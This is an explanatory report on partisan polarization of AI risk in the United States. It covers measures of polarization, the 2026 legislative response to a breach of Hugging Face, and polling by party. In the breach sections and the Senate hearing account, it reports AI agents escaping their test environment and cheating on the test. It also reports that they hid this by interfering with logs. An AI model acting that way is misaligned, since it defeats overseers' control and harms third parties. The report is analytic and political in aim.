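# Partisan polarization of AI risk after a crisis

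## What it means for a risk to become a party question

A risk becomes a party question when knowing how people vote helps predict whether they think the danger is real. In the United States this happened slowly to climate change and quickly to COVID-19. It has not happened to most dangers. For example, few people could guess how someone votes from their opinion of aircraft maintenance.

Artificial intelligence faced the same test in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without authorization. In September, a researcher who had resigned from the AI laboratory Anthropic publicly warned about the technology, as did the heads of several leading laboratories. Shocks like these can bring the parties together or lead them to take opposing sides. It is hard to tell which has happened, because "polarization" has several meanings and the same poll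 numbers can fit more than one of them.

### The party gap

Let D be the percentage of Democrats who hold some view, for instance that AI poses a serious danger, and let R be the percentage of Republicans who hold it. The party gap, in percentage points, is

G = D − R

and between an earlier poll and a later one it changes by

ΔG = ΔD − ΔR

where Δ stands for the later figure minus the earlier one.

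In a hypothetical example, an incident raises concern about AI from 60% to 80% among Democrats and from 58% to 64% among Republicans. Concern rises in both parties, but the gap between them grows from 2 percentage points to 16. It would be fair to say both that the incident alarmed the whole country and that it drove the parties apart.

ΔG is therefore a poor guide on its own. If Democratic concern had risen by 6 points and Republican concern had fallen by 8, the gap would also have gone from 2 to 16. But Republicans would now be evenly split on whether there was a problem at all, a much worse starting point for a law that needs votes from both parties.

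G is negative when Republicans are the more worried party, so issue polarization means growth in the absolute size of the gap. A move from −6 to +6 changes G by 12 points but involves no issue polarization, because the parties have traded places and the gap is the same size. With 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans in each of two polls, chance alone can shift the measured change in the gap by about 9 points in either direction (at the 95% level). The invented 14-point change is larger than that, but a 5-point change could be due to chance.

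### Sorting

A party gap can also grow without anybody changing their mind, through sorting, the process by which like-minded people end up in the same party. In *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina uses an imaginary electorate of 300 people to distinguish sorting from polarization. The table below adds a last column to Fiorina's head counts, showing the party gap that follows from them.

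| Electorate | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap in holding liberal views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives | 40 points |
| After pure polarization | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives | 40 points |
| After pure sorting | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives | 100 points |

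Under pure polarization, the middle disappears but the gap between the parties stays the same. The gap more than doubles under pure sorting, even though the country has exactly as many liberals, moderates and conservatives as before. The party gap is therefore a good measure of how closely opinion follows party. It is a poor measure of how far apart citizens are, so a wide gap does not prove that the public has moved to extremes. For the politics of a risk, the link with party usually matters more, because parties write the laws.

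Sorting can happen when people adopt their party's view or switch to the party that shares theirs. It can also happen without anyone changing, as older voters with mixed views die and more consistent younger ones replace them. Fiorina reports that people change their views more often than their party, with abortion a possible exception. Replacement takes decades, so when a partisan gap opens within weeks of an incident, most of it presumably comes from people changing their answers.

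Scholars long disagreed about whether Americans had moved apart on issues or had only sorted into parties that matched their views. Fiorina held that the public had sorted but not polarized. Alan Abramowitz, replying to Fiorina in *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013), called sorting and polarization two sides of the same phenomenon and found both among the large majority of the public. The best recent evidence favors Abramowitz's view that the public has polarized as well as sorted. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) measured polarization without using party labels. They had an algorithm split respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters, into the two most coherent groups it could find, based on their answers on 14 issues. Sorting increased, and so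 did the average distance between the groups, which grew 64%, from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024 on a scale from 0 to 1. Effectively all of that growth in distance came between 2008 and 2020.

The two groups moved in opposite directions on seven of the 14 issues, and in the same direction at different speeds on the other seven. The invented AI example follows the second pattern, so it is not unusual. But none of the 14 issues, which include abortion, health insurance and racial inequality, is a technological danger.

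### Disliking the other side

Affective polarization is dislike of the other party's supporters, whatever the issue. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard measure, a "feeling thermometer" on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The score is the rating of one's own party minus the rating of the other. The American average rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people came to like the other party less, while they liked their own about as much as ever.

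Partisan dislike also affects decisions outside politics. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues review, participants chose between two high school students for a scholarship, and about 80% of partisans on each side picked the student from their own party. Even when the other party's student had clearly better grades, partisans chose that student no more than 30% of the time.

Dislike between parties doesn't require disagreement about policy. Iyengar and colleagues point to settings in which dislike grew while differences over issues shrank. A country whose parties detest each other can therefore still agree that a technology such as AI is dangerous. But once one party takes up the warning, dislike gives the other party's voters a reason to distrust it that has nothing to do with the technology.

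The source of the dislike is less settled. Iyengar and colleagues attribute much of it to sorting, since people whose religion, race and ideology all line up with their party meet fewer opponents they have anything in common with. But Ojer and colleagues, whose analysis appears in the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), found that the parties were growing more mixed in ideology, especially the Democrats after 2010, which is hard to reconcile with sorting as the cause.

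Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization?*, doubts the measurements themselves, arguing that many partisans use survey answers, which have no consequences for them, to cheer for their party. About one in five baseball fans in a survey of northeastern states said they would be upset if their child married a fan of the rival club, close to the share of Democrats who said the same about a Republican. When researchers paid respondents for correct answers to factual questions, nearly half of the partisan misperceptions disappeared. Part of any party gap on AI risk may be cheering of this kind. That part would still affect politics, because elected officials read the polls, but it should be easier to change than a settled belief.

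### Who disagrees, and about what

Politicians can divide over an issue long before voters do. On abortion, Fiorina notes, delegates to the two parties' conventions had begun to diverge before the Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in 1973. Ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades longer to divide along the same lines, and they never did so completely. Writing for the Hoover Institution, Fiorina cites 2016 survey data in which a fifth of self-described strong Democrats were pro-life and a third of strong Republicans were pro-choice. Fiorina thinks politicians and activists usually take sides first, and the voters who pay attention follow. If leaders in Washington have already begun to take sides after an AI incident, polls that show little partisan division among voters are therefore weak evidence that it will stay that way.

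People can also agree that a danger is real but disagree about the remedy. Two voters may both fear AI systems that slip out of their owners' control, while one wants a strict national regulator and the other wants to leave the matter to the states. The poll questions "how worried are you?" and "do you support this bill?" measure different things, so the partisan gap may be wide on one and narrow on the other. On climate change, for example, the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research describes parties that disagree about the cause but still seem to find some common ground on what to do.

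### Identity-protective reasoning

Ignorance of science does not seem to explain why people judge a physical or technical danger by party. If it did, people who understand science better should agree more. The Cultural Cognition Project, the research group of the Yale law professor Dan Kahan, tested this on climate change and found the reverse. The people with the most scientific literacy and the strongest technical reasoning were not the most worried, and disagreement between people of opposing cultural outlooks was greatest among them.

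Kahan's explanation starts with what a belief does for the person who holds it. One voter's opinion about climate change or AI has almost no effect on that voter's safety, because one person's emissions are trivial, a single ballot almost never decides an election, and one person's worry will not lead OpenAI to redesign its agents. But the same opinion can matter a good deal to the voter's relationships. If friends and family regard worry about AI as a mark of the other side, a voter who says the worry is justified may lose their trust or friendship. It then makes sense for the voter, consciously or not, to judge evidence by whether accepting it would set them against their own group. This is called identity-protective reasoning. People who reason well are better at it, which would explain why they end up further apart. It benefits each person socially but leads the country to make worse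 decisions about the risk.

The group in question is mostly a person's own social circle rather than the party itself. Kahan, in a passage published by the Cultural Cognition Project, doubts that many ordinary people define themselves by ideology, and treats political outlook as a proxy for the circles of people they depend on. There is some evidence that political disagreement can end relationships. UC Irvine's *New study finds increase in 'political breakups'* summarizes research by Güngör and Ditto on people who had lost a relationship over politics. Of the Democrats among them, 66% said they had ended it themselves, compared with 27% of the Republicans. The research concerned political differences in general, though, and a friendship that survives a disagreement over immigration or a president would probably survive one over AI.

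The main criticism is that honest people who trust different sources would produce the same pattern. Suppose two voters each put the chance that AI is seriously dangerous at 50%, and a federal agency then issues a warning. The first voter thinks the agency would issue one 90% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, this voter should now be about 82% confident. The second voter agrees with the 90% figure but thinks the agency would issue a warning 80% of the time even if there were no danger, and so should move only to about 53%. The two voters now differ by 29 points, although both reasoned correctly from the same warning and neither was protecting anything.

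More facts do not always close such a gap. *Bayesian Polarization* (2025) proves that people who update rationally on the same public evidence can move apart on all of several connected questions, and stay apart, even though no public evidence could do this if there were only one question. Learning that the answers are linked can be enough to cause this. Suppose one person gives a 60% probability to "AI is dangerous" and, independently, 60% to "the experts who warn about it are reliable", while another gives 40% to each. Both then learn that the two claims are either both true or both false. The first person should rise to about 69% on both claims and the second should drop to about 31%, which widens the gap between them from 20 points to about 38.

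This weakens Kahan's best evidence, since well-informed people have also had more time to absorb what their trusted sources tell them. Experiments have not settled the matter either. The typical study gives partisans evidence that favors or embarrasses their side and checks whether they rate it differently. But Democrats and Republicans differ in their prior beliefs as well as their loyalties, and a person who sensibly doubts a surprising claim responds the same way as one who is defending their party. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the standard designs often cannot distinguish the two motives.

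One result favors Kahan's account. In an experiment with American and English participants, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment* found that people with opposing cultural values disagreed less about the scientific evidence on climate change after learning that geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate, was being considered as a solution. News about a remedy is not evidence about whether the planet is warming, so it is odd that it changed how people read the science. A defender of the trust account could answer that the news changed what skeptics thought of the scientists' motives. Both processes are probably at work, but nobody has measured their proportions well, and the proportions matter in practice. If the problem is distrust, a warning from a source that Republicans already believe should change their views, but if it is identity,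 they may not heed even a warning they believe until they can agree with it without being penalized socially.

### Why party division matters for policy

Some protective measures work only if most people follow them, and people who think the other party has invented or exaggerated a danger have less reason to comply. This matters more for public health than for AI, where the rules apply mainly to a few companies, though state governments would still have to cooperate. Laws also last longer when both parties support them. If one party passes an AI safety law alone, the other can campaign on repealing it, and companies will consider that when deciding whether to spend money on compliance.

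Congress often passes no law on a party question, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate and neither party usually has that many. Fiorina argues in *Polarization Is Not the Problem* that the missing votes are hard to find because each party represents a minority of the public and fights for a majority at every election, so each gains more from making the other look bad than from working with it to solve a problem.

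A risk may also get more attention when the parties disagree about it. Agreement between parties can mean that neither cares, and a danger that everyone vaguely acknowledges may go years without a hearing. A party that expects to win votes on the issue has a reason to put it on the agenda and make its opponents take a position. Civil rights is an example. Fiorina cites research by Carmines and Stimson, which found that the parties in Congress began to diverge after the 1958 elections brought in a large class of liberal Democrats, apparently over race. The major civil rights laws followed in 1964 and 1965, though they also needed Republican votes to pass the Senate.

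## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and the political response to it

### AI policy from 2023 to mid-2026

For most of the three years before the breach, politicians in both parties acknowledged that AI might be dangerous, but Congress did little about it. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published an outline for licensing the companies that build powerful models. OpenAI was also calling for licenses, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS. The next month, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. In 2024, a bipartisan working group under Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and build safeguards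 around it. Congress hardly followed up, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

When Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, and he did not issue a full order of his own until June 2026. In the meantime, much of the fighting in Washington was over federal preemption, in which a national rule overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2025 Senate Republicans tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill. Senate rules limit what such a bill may contain, so the Commerce Committee rewrote the moratorium as a condition for receiving federal broadband money (described in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*). On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

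The states went ahead with their own legislation. After California's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, legislators there and elsewhere focused less on making companies liable for harm and more on requiring disclosure (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Two of the resulting bills became law, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York. Both require large developers to publish their plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. New York's senate passed the RAISE Act by 58 votes to 1, when Republicans held about a third of its seats.

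The Trump administration began to change its tone on AI risk in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes officials who had dismissed the national security risks of AI for months and then began to address them. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Anthropic models after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

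Also that June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious bipartisan draft of a federal law, the Great American AI Act. It would have set rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the draft would do more harm than good as written. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, found a gap that soon looked awkward. Unlike the state laws, the draft did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident.

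### The breach and the first bills

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its AI agents' hacking abilities when the agents escaped their testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the models involved had not yet been released.

Two bipartisan bills appeared on July 23, within days of the news. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. In an emergency, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A company without a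 switch would face fines of up to $2 million a day, and one that ignored a shutdown order up to $20 million a day, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. In describing the bill, Lieu talked about rogue systems and catastrophic harm, while Moran said that AI should keep advancing and that people should stay able to control it.

The other bill was the FRONTIER Act, a shorter successor to the Obernolte–Trahan draft. Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill kept a narrower preemption clause. According to the think tank FAI, the clause would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly left states their authority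 over how people deploy and use AI.

The first response in Congress was bipartisan but slow. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some of the delay had nothing to do with party, since Congress has long been reluctant to regulate technology companies. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety had stalled repeatedly before the breach.

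### The September warnings

OpenAI published its own investigation of the breach at the end of August, with many details blacked out. On September 8, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. That week, three Anthropic researchers said publicly that they saw a greater than 10% chance that AI would kill every human within a decade.

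Hawley quoted that estimate in a September 10 letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The letter opened an investigation by the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, which Hawley chairs. Solender and Curi (2026), in *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach*, report that Hawley gave Altman until October 1 to answer 16 questions and called OpenAI "reckless" for not acting more drastically once its staff knew the agents had gone astray. On the same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, demanded that OpenAI immediately give federal cybersecurity agencies the access they needed to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both senators that it had investigated thoroughly and was strengthening its security.

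Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a much stricter bill. It would ban "superintelligent" AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that "we must pace the frontier", meaning slow the development of the most capable models. His reasons were AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet, and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Altman agreed that weekend and asked for the government's help with international coordination.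 Leaders at Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also called for restraint, and on Monday Microsoft published a code of conduct meant to keep humans in control of AI.

Politicians in both parties took the warnings seriously at first. Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis* that Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei had convinced him that "we must slow down development". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, compared the moment to the rise of social media, when Congress left companies to regulate themselves. He favored placing independent monitors inside the laboratories. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, rejected an emergency moratorium but proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the laboratories,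 and offered to recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution".

### The "hoax" posts

Trump dismissed the warnings on Sunday, September 13, during a visit to Ireland, blaming "negative forces" for raising things that would never happen. On Monday he went much further in a series of Truth Social posts, calling the idea of AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a hoax (quoted by the Associated Press in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He wrote that there was "a SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, that only China was happy about it, and that the one guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That afternoon Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during Huang's on-stage interview in Los Angeles and told the audience over the speaker that the robots would not be taking over.

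Trump's posts were a strong party cue, meaning a signal from a party's leaders that tells supporters what people like them believe. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that he grouped the warnings with climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, subjects on which Republican voters already knew their side. He also accused Democrats of stirring up the panic. That accusation was exaggerated, because the loudest warnings had come from the companies that build the technology, and Musk had spent heavily to get Trump elected. But a voter who followed politics only casually would have learned from the posts to associate worry about AI with Democrats.

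In the posts, Trump also claimed credit for having stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which concedes that an AI company can do such things. He asked why the leaders of an industry would seek rules that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, had been making nearly the opposite complaint, that the big laboratories wanted rules to protect themselves from competition. This complaint was common among the president's allies in Silicon Valley. Sacks said the laboratories could slow down on their own if they were so worried.

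### How Republicans responded

Republicans in Congress did not fall in line. On September 15, the day after the posts, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their bill for a federal program to evaluate advanced AI, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported. By September 18 more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relays what several of them said:

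- Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina said flatly that it was "not a hoax" and that whoever was telling Trump otherwise should look at what Anthropic had seen.
- Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "the Terminator risk", in which AI systems become something like an independent species that no longer works for people.
- Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's view "the least popular position in America".
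- Representatives Ralph Norman of South Carolina and Jeff Van Drew of New Jersey, who usually stay close to Trump, also disagreed with him on the record.

The dozen or so Republicans who openly disagreed with Trump are a small share of the roughly 270 in Congress, and lawmakers who agreed with him had less reason to talk to a reporter about it. Still, that is a lot of open dissent for a party that rarely contradicts him. Cramer's remark suggests that one reason was that Republicans thought voters disagreed with Trump. Tillis was also retiring, so he didn't risk losing a primary.

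Other Republicans sided with the president. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) found Republicans at the Capitol on September 23 who dismissed the apocalyptic warnings as a way for AI companies to make money. They seemed to trust the technology but not the companies that make it. Johnson defended Trump more carefully, saying that the alarm came suspiciously close to an election and that the hoax was only the claim that everyone would be dead in ten years. Republicans who accepted that reading could vote for rules against AI-driven hacking without contradicting the president.

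The House recessed that week until after the midterm elections. Before leaving, it passed one bill related to AI, on the electricity costs of data centers.

### The Senate hearing

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue" AI on September 30. Altman declined an invitation to testify. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in its test, and that roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, called such incidents "warning shots".

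Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports disagreements that did not follow party lines. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, feared that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not accept similar limits. Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, made much the same point. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, challenged them, doubting that China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy. Hawley, a Republican, wanted companies to pay for any damage their systems cause, a position that progressive Democrats could easily have taken.

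The hearing is weak evidence about the parties as a whole, because subcommittees attract members who care about their subject and Hawley had been working on AI with Democrats since 2023. But it does show that senators were still arguing about the substance two weeks after Trump tried to make the issue a question of loyalty.

### The split among Democrats

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but agreed on little else. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called a caucus meeting for September 15 to discuss what to do, and former President Obama was privately urging the party to make AI a top priority. Some Democrats wanted Sanders and Casar's ban. Gallego wanted a bipartisan select committee with subpoena power, and Van Hollen wanted federal safety reviews. On September 16, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia led a bipartisan House group in calling for urgent regulation, according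 to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026).

The most bitter argument was about preemption. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft under negotiation in the Senate. The draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate's leaders urging binding federal standards and asking Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker national ones. The letter's signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to the conservative Institute for Family Studies (ARI, 2026).

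By October many Democrats feared that Republicans would push through a bill of their choosing after the election, before the new Congress took office. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, identify two candidates. One was a Senate bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating it but were far from a deal. The other was the FRONTIER Act, which many Democrats considered unacceptable because of its preemption clause. Party leaders also resented Trahan for proposing it without going through them.

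Democrats responded with their own plans. Beyer and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, previewed a bill that included a federal standard-setting agency and an emergency switch. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called for the government and independent experts to oversee frontier models constantly, and left out preemption. Adam Thierer, an analyst who favors lighter regulation, replied that there would be no national compromise without preemption. People on both sides said they wanted safety rules, but one side now insisted that any deal include preemption, and the other would not accept a deal that did.

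### The administration after September

The White House acted as if the danger was real. In early October it set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to report on the technology's risks. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue" and gave partial support to the FRONTIER Act. By December the Force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a proposed licensing system as in effect a formal version of what the administration was already doing.

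Republicans were therefore getting different signals from Trump's words and the government's actions. This may have helped the dissenters, because they could support some oversight without opposing anything the administration did. The difference may have mattered less to ordinary voters, who were far more likely to have heard the word "hoax" than the name of a task force.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

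No frontier AI bill had become law by December 4. Hashim and colleagues count three major proposals. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Democrats leading it | Republicans leading it | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Jacobs and Beyer | Rep. Celeste Maloy of Utah | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
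| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | None | Government approval before a company may release an advanced model, with testing by independent organizations |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | None | Testing by independent organizations, no binding federal safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors released as a discussion draft on December 2, is the strictest of the three. It would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take effect after 18 months.

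None of the three overrides stronger state laws, whereas in June the main bipartisan draft depended on preemption. The FRONTIER Act may have lost its Republican supporters because of this change. It had three in July, when it still limited the states, but Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan said that they were still talking. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act, however, suggests that Republicans do not always insist on preemption. In Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy praises the bill for letting Utah and other states write their own safeguards, an argument similar to that of the Republicans who voted down the moratorium in 2025.

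Narrower bipartisan bills were also still pending. Lieu, newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the kill switch powers before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Bills that have not passed expire with the old Congress on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the new Congress after their gains in November, so they will decide which AI bills come to a vote. They will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

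## Party differences in American opinion on AI risk, measured over time

In October 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to think AI was risky. By September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried, though most of the gap seems to have opened before the Hugging Face breach. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the question. That September, Democrats and Republicans were about 25 points apart on whether AI was developing too fast, but Harris and Trump voters were only 10 points apart on whether it might destroy humanity.

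### Near agreement up to 2025

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans were more concerned than Democrats in the early years, but by 2025 the two parties were almost equally concerned.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison got a similar result when they surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. Eom, Mackey and colleagues reported in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. They published the results in June 2026, a month before the breach. Answers differed more by age than by party, with 57% of people aged 18 to 25 seeing that level of risk, compared with 44% of those aged 65 and over.

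In the same survey, 54% of Democrats supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 45% of Republicans. Some of that gap probably reflects the parties' general views on federal spending, because the gap on industry funding was only 4 points. Still, the result doesn't suggest that Democrats already thought of AI as a Republican project.

In a December 2025 Fox News survey, 8 in 10 voters wanted careful development of AI and 2 in 10 wanted rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). Most voters in every group chose careful development, but Republicans and conservatives were somewhat more likely than Democrats and liberals to choose rapid development.

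### The first half of 2026

By March 2026 the parties looked much further apart. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI, a gap of 21 points. Counting those who were somewhat concerned as well, the figures were 89% and 78%, a gap of 11 points, so most Republicans were also worried, but less intensely. Strong concern now varied more by party than by age, with between 31% and 39% of each generation very concerned.

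How much of the change from 2 points to 21 was real is unclear, because Quinnipiac asked people by telephone how concerned they were, while the Wisconsin team asked in a web survey how risky AI would be for society. Questions about AI's consequences still produced small partisan gaps in early 2026. In the Quinnipiac poll, 59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the same 7-point gap on whether AI's effect on the country over the next ten years would be negative. Democrats had probably become more worried than Republicans over the winter, but by less than the two headline figures suggest.

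The Annenberg surveys are especially useful because the center asked mostly the same people the same questions twice. It interviewed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, with 1,241 taking part both times. The second round ended four days before members of Congress introduced the first bills responding to the breach. Most respondents must have answered before they heard of the breach, so the survey is best read as a measure of opinion just before the crisis.

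Between the two rounds, opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. That is a very large shift for four months, but it happened in both parties and didn't widen the gap between them, which went from 18 points to 15. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI also rose slightly in both parties, and that gap went from 24 points to 22. Both changes in the gap could easily be due to chance.

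Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported that the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop in any political group. Republicans were still the most trusting group, and they still viewed AI more favorably than Democrats did. In an April survey by Fox News (2026), 53% of Republicans viewed AI favorably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavorably.

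Few people in either party were thinking about AI when they decided how to vote. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between May 29 and June 3, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). This makes the pre-crisis polls an unreliable baseline, because people who give an opinion little weight may change it easily when a politician they trust takes a position.

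### September and October 2026

Politico's pollster surveyed 2,064 adults on September 13–15, while the laboratories' warnings and Trump's "hoax" posts were both in the news. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 70% of people who voted for Harris in 2024 and 60% of those who voted for Trump saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, notes that the 17% who were almost certain that it could were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

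On September 18–21, a few days after the posts, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A week later, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC polled 2,140 adults. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

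The table shows these results alongside the earlier ones. Its two rows from the Politico poll compare Harris voters with Trump voters, groups that are similar but not identical to Democrats and Republicans.

| View | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 45% | 38% | 7 |
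| Same question | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 49% | 28% | 21 |
| AI risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| AI is developing too fast | Ortutay and Sanders, September 2026 | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
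| Development should pause | The Express Tribune, September 2026 | 58% | 44% | 14 |
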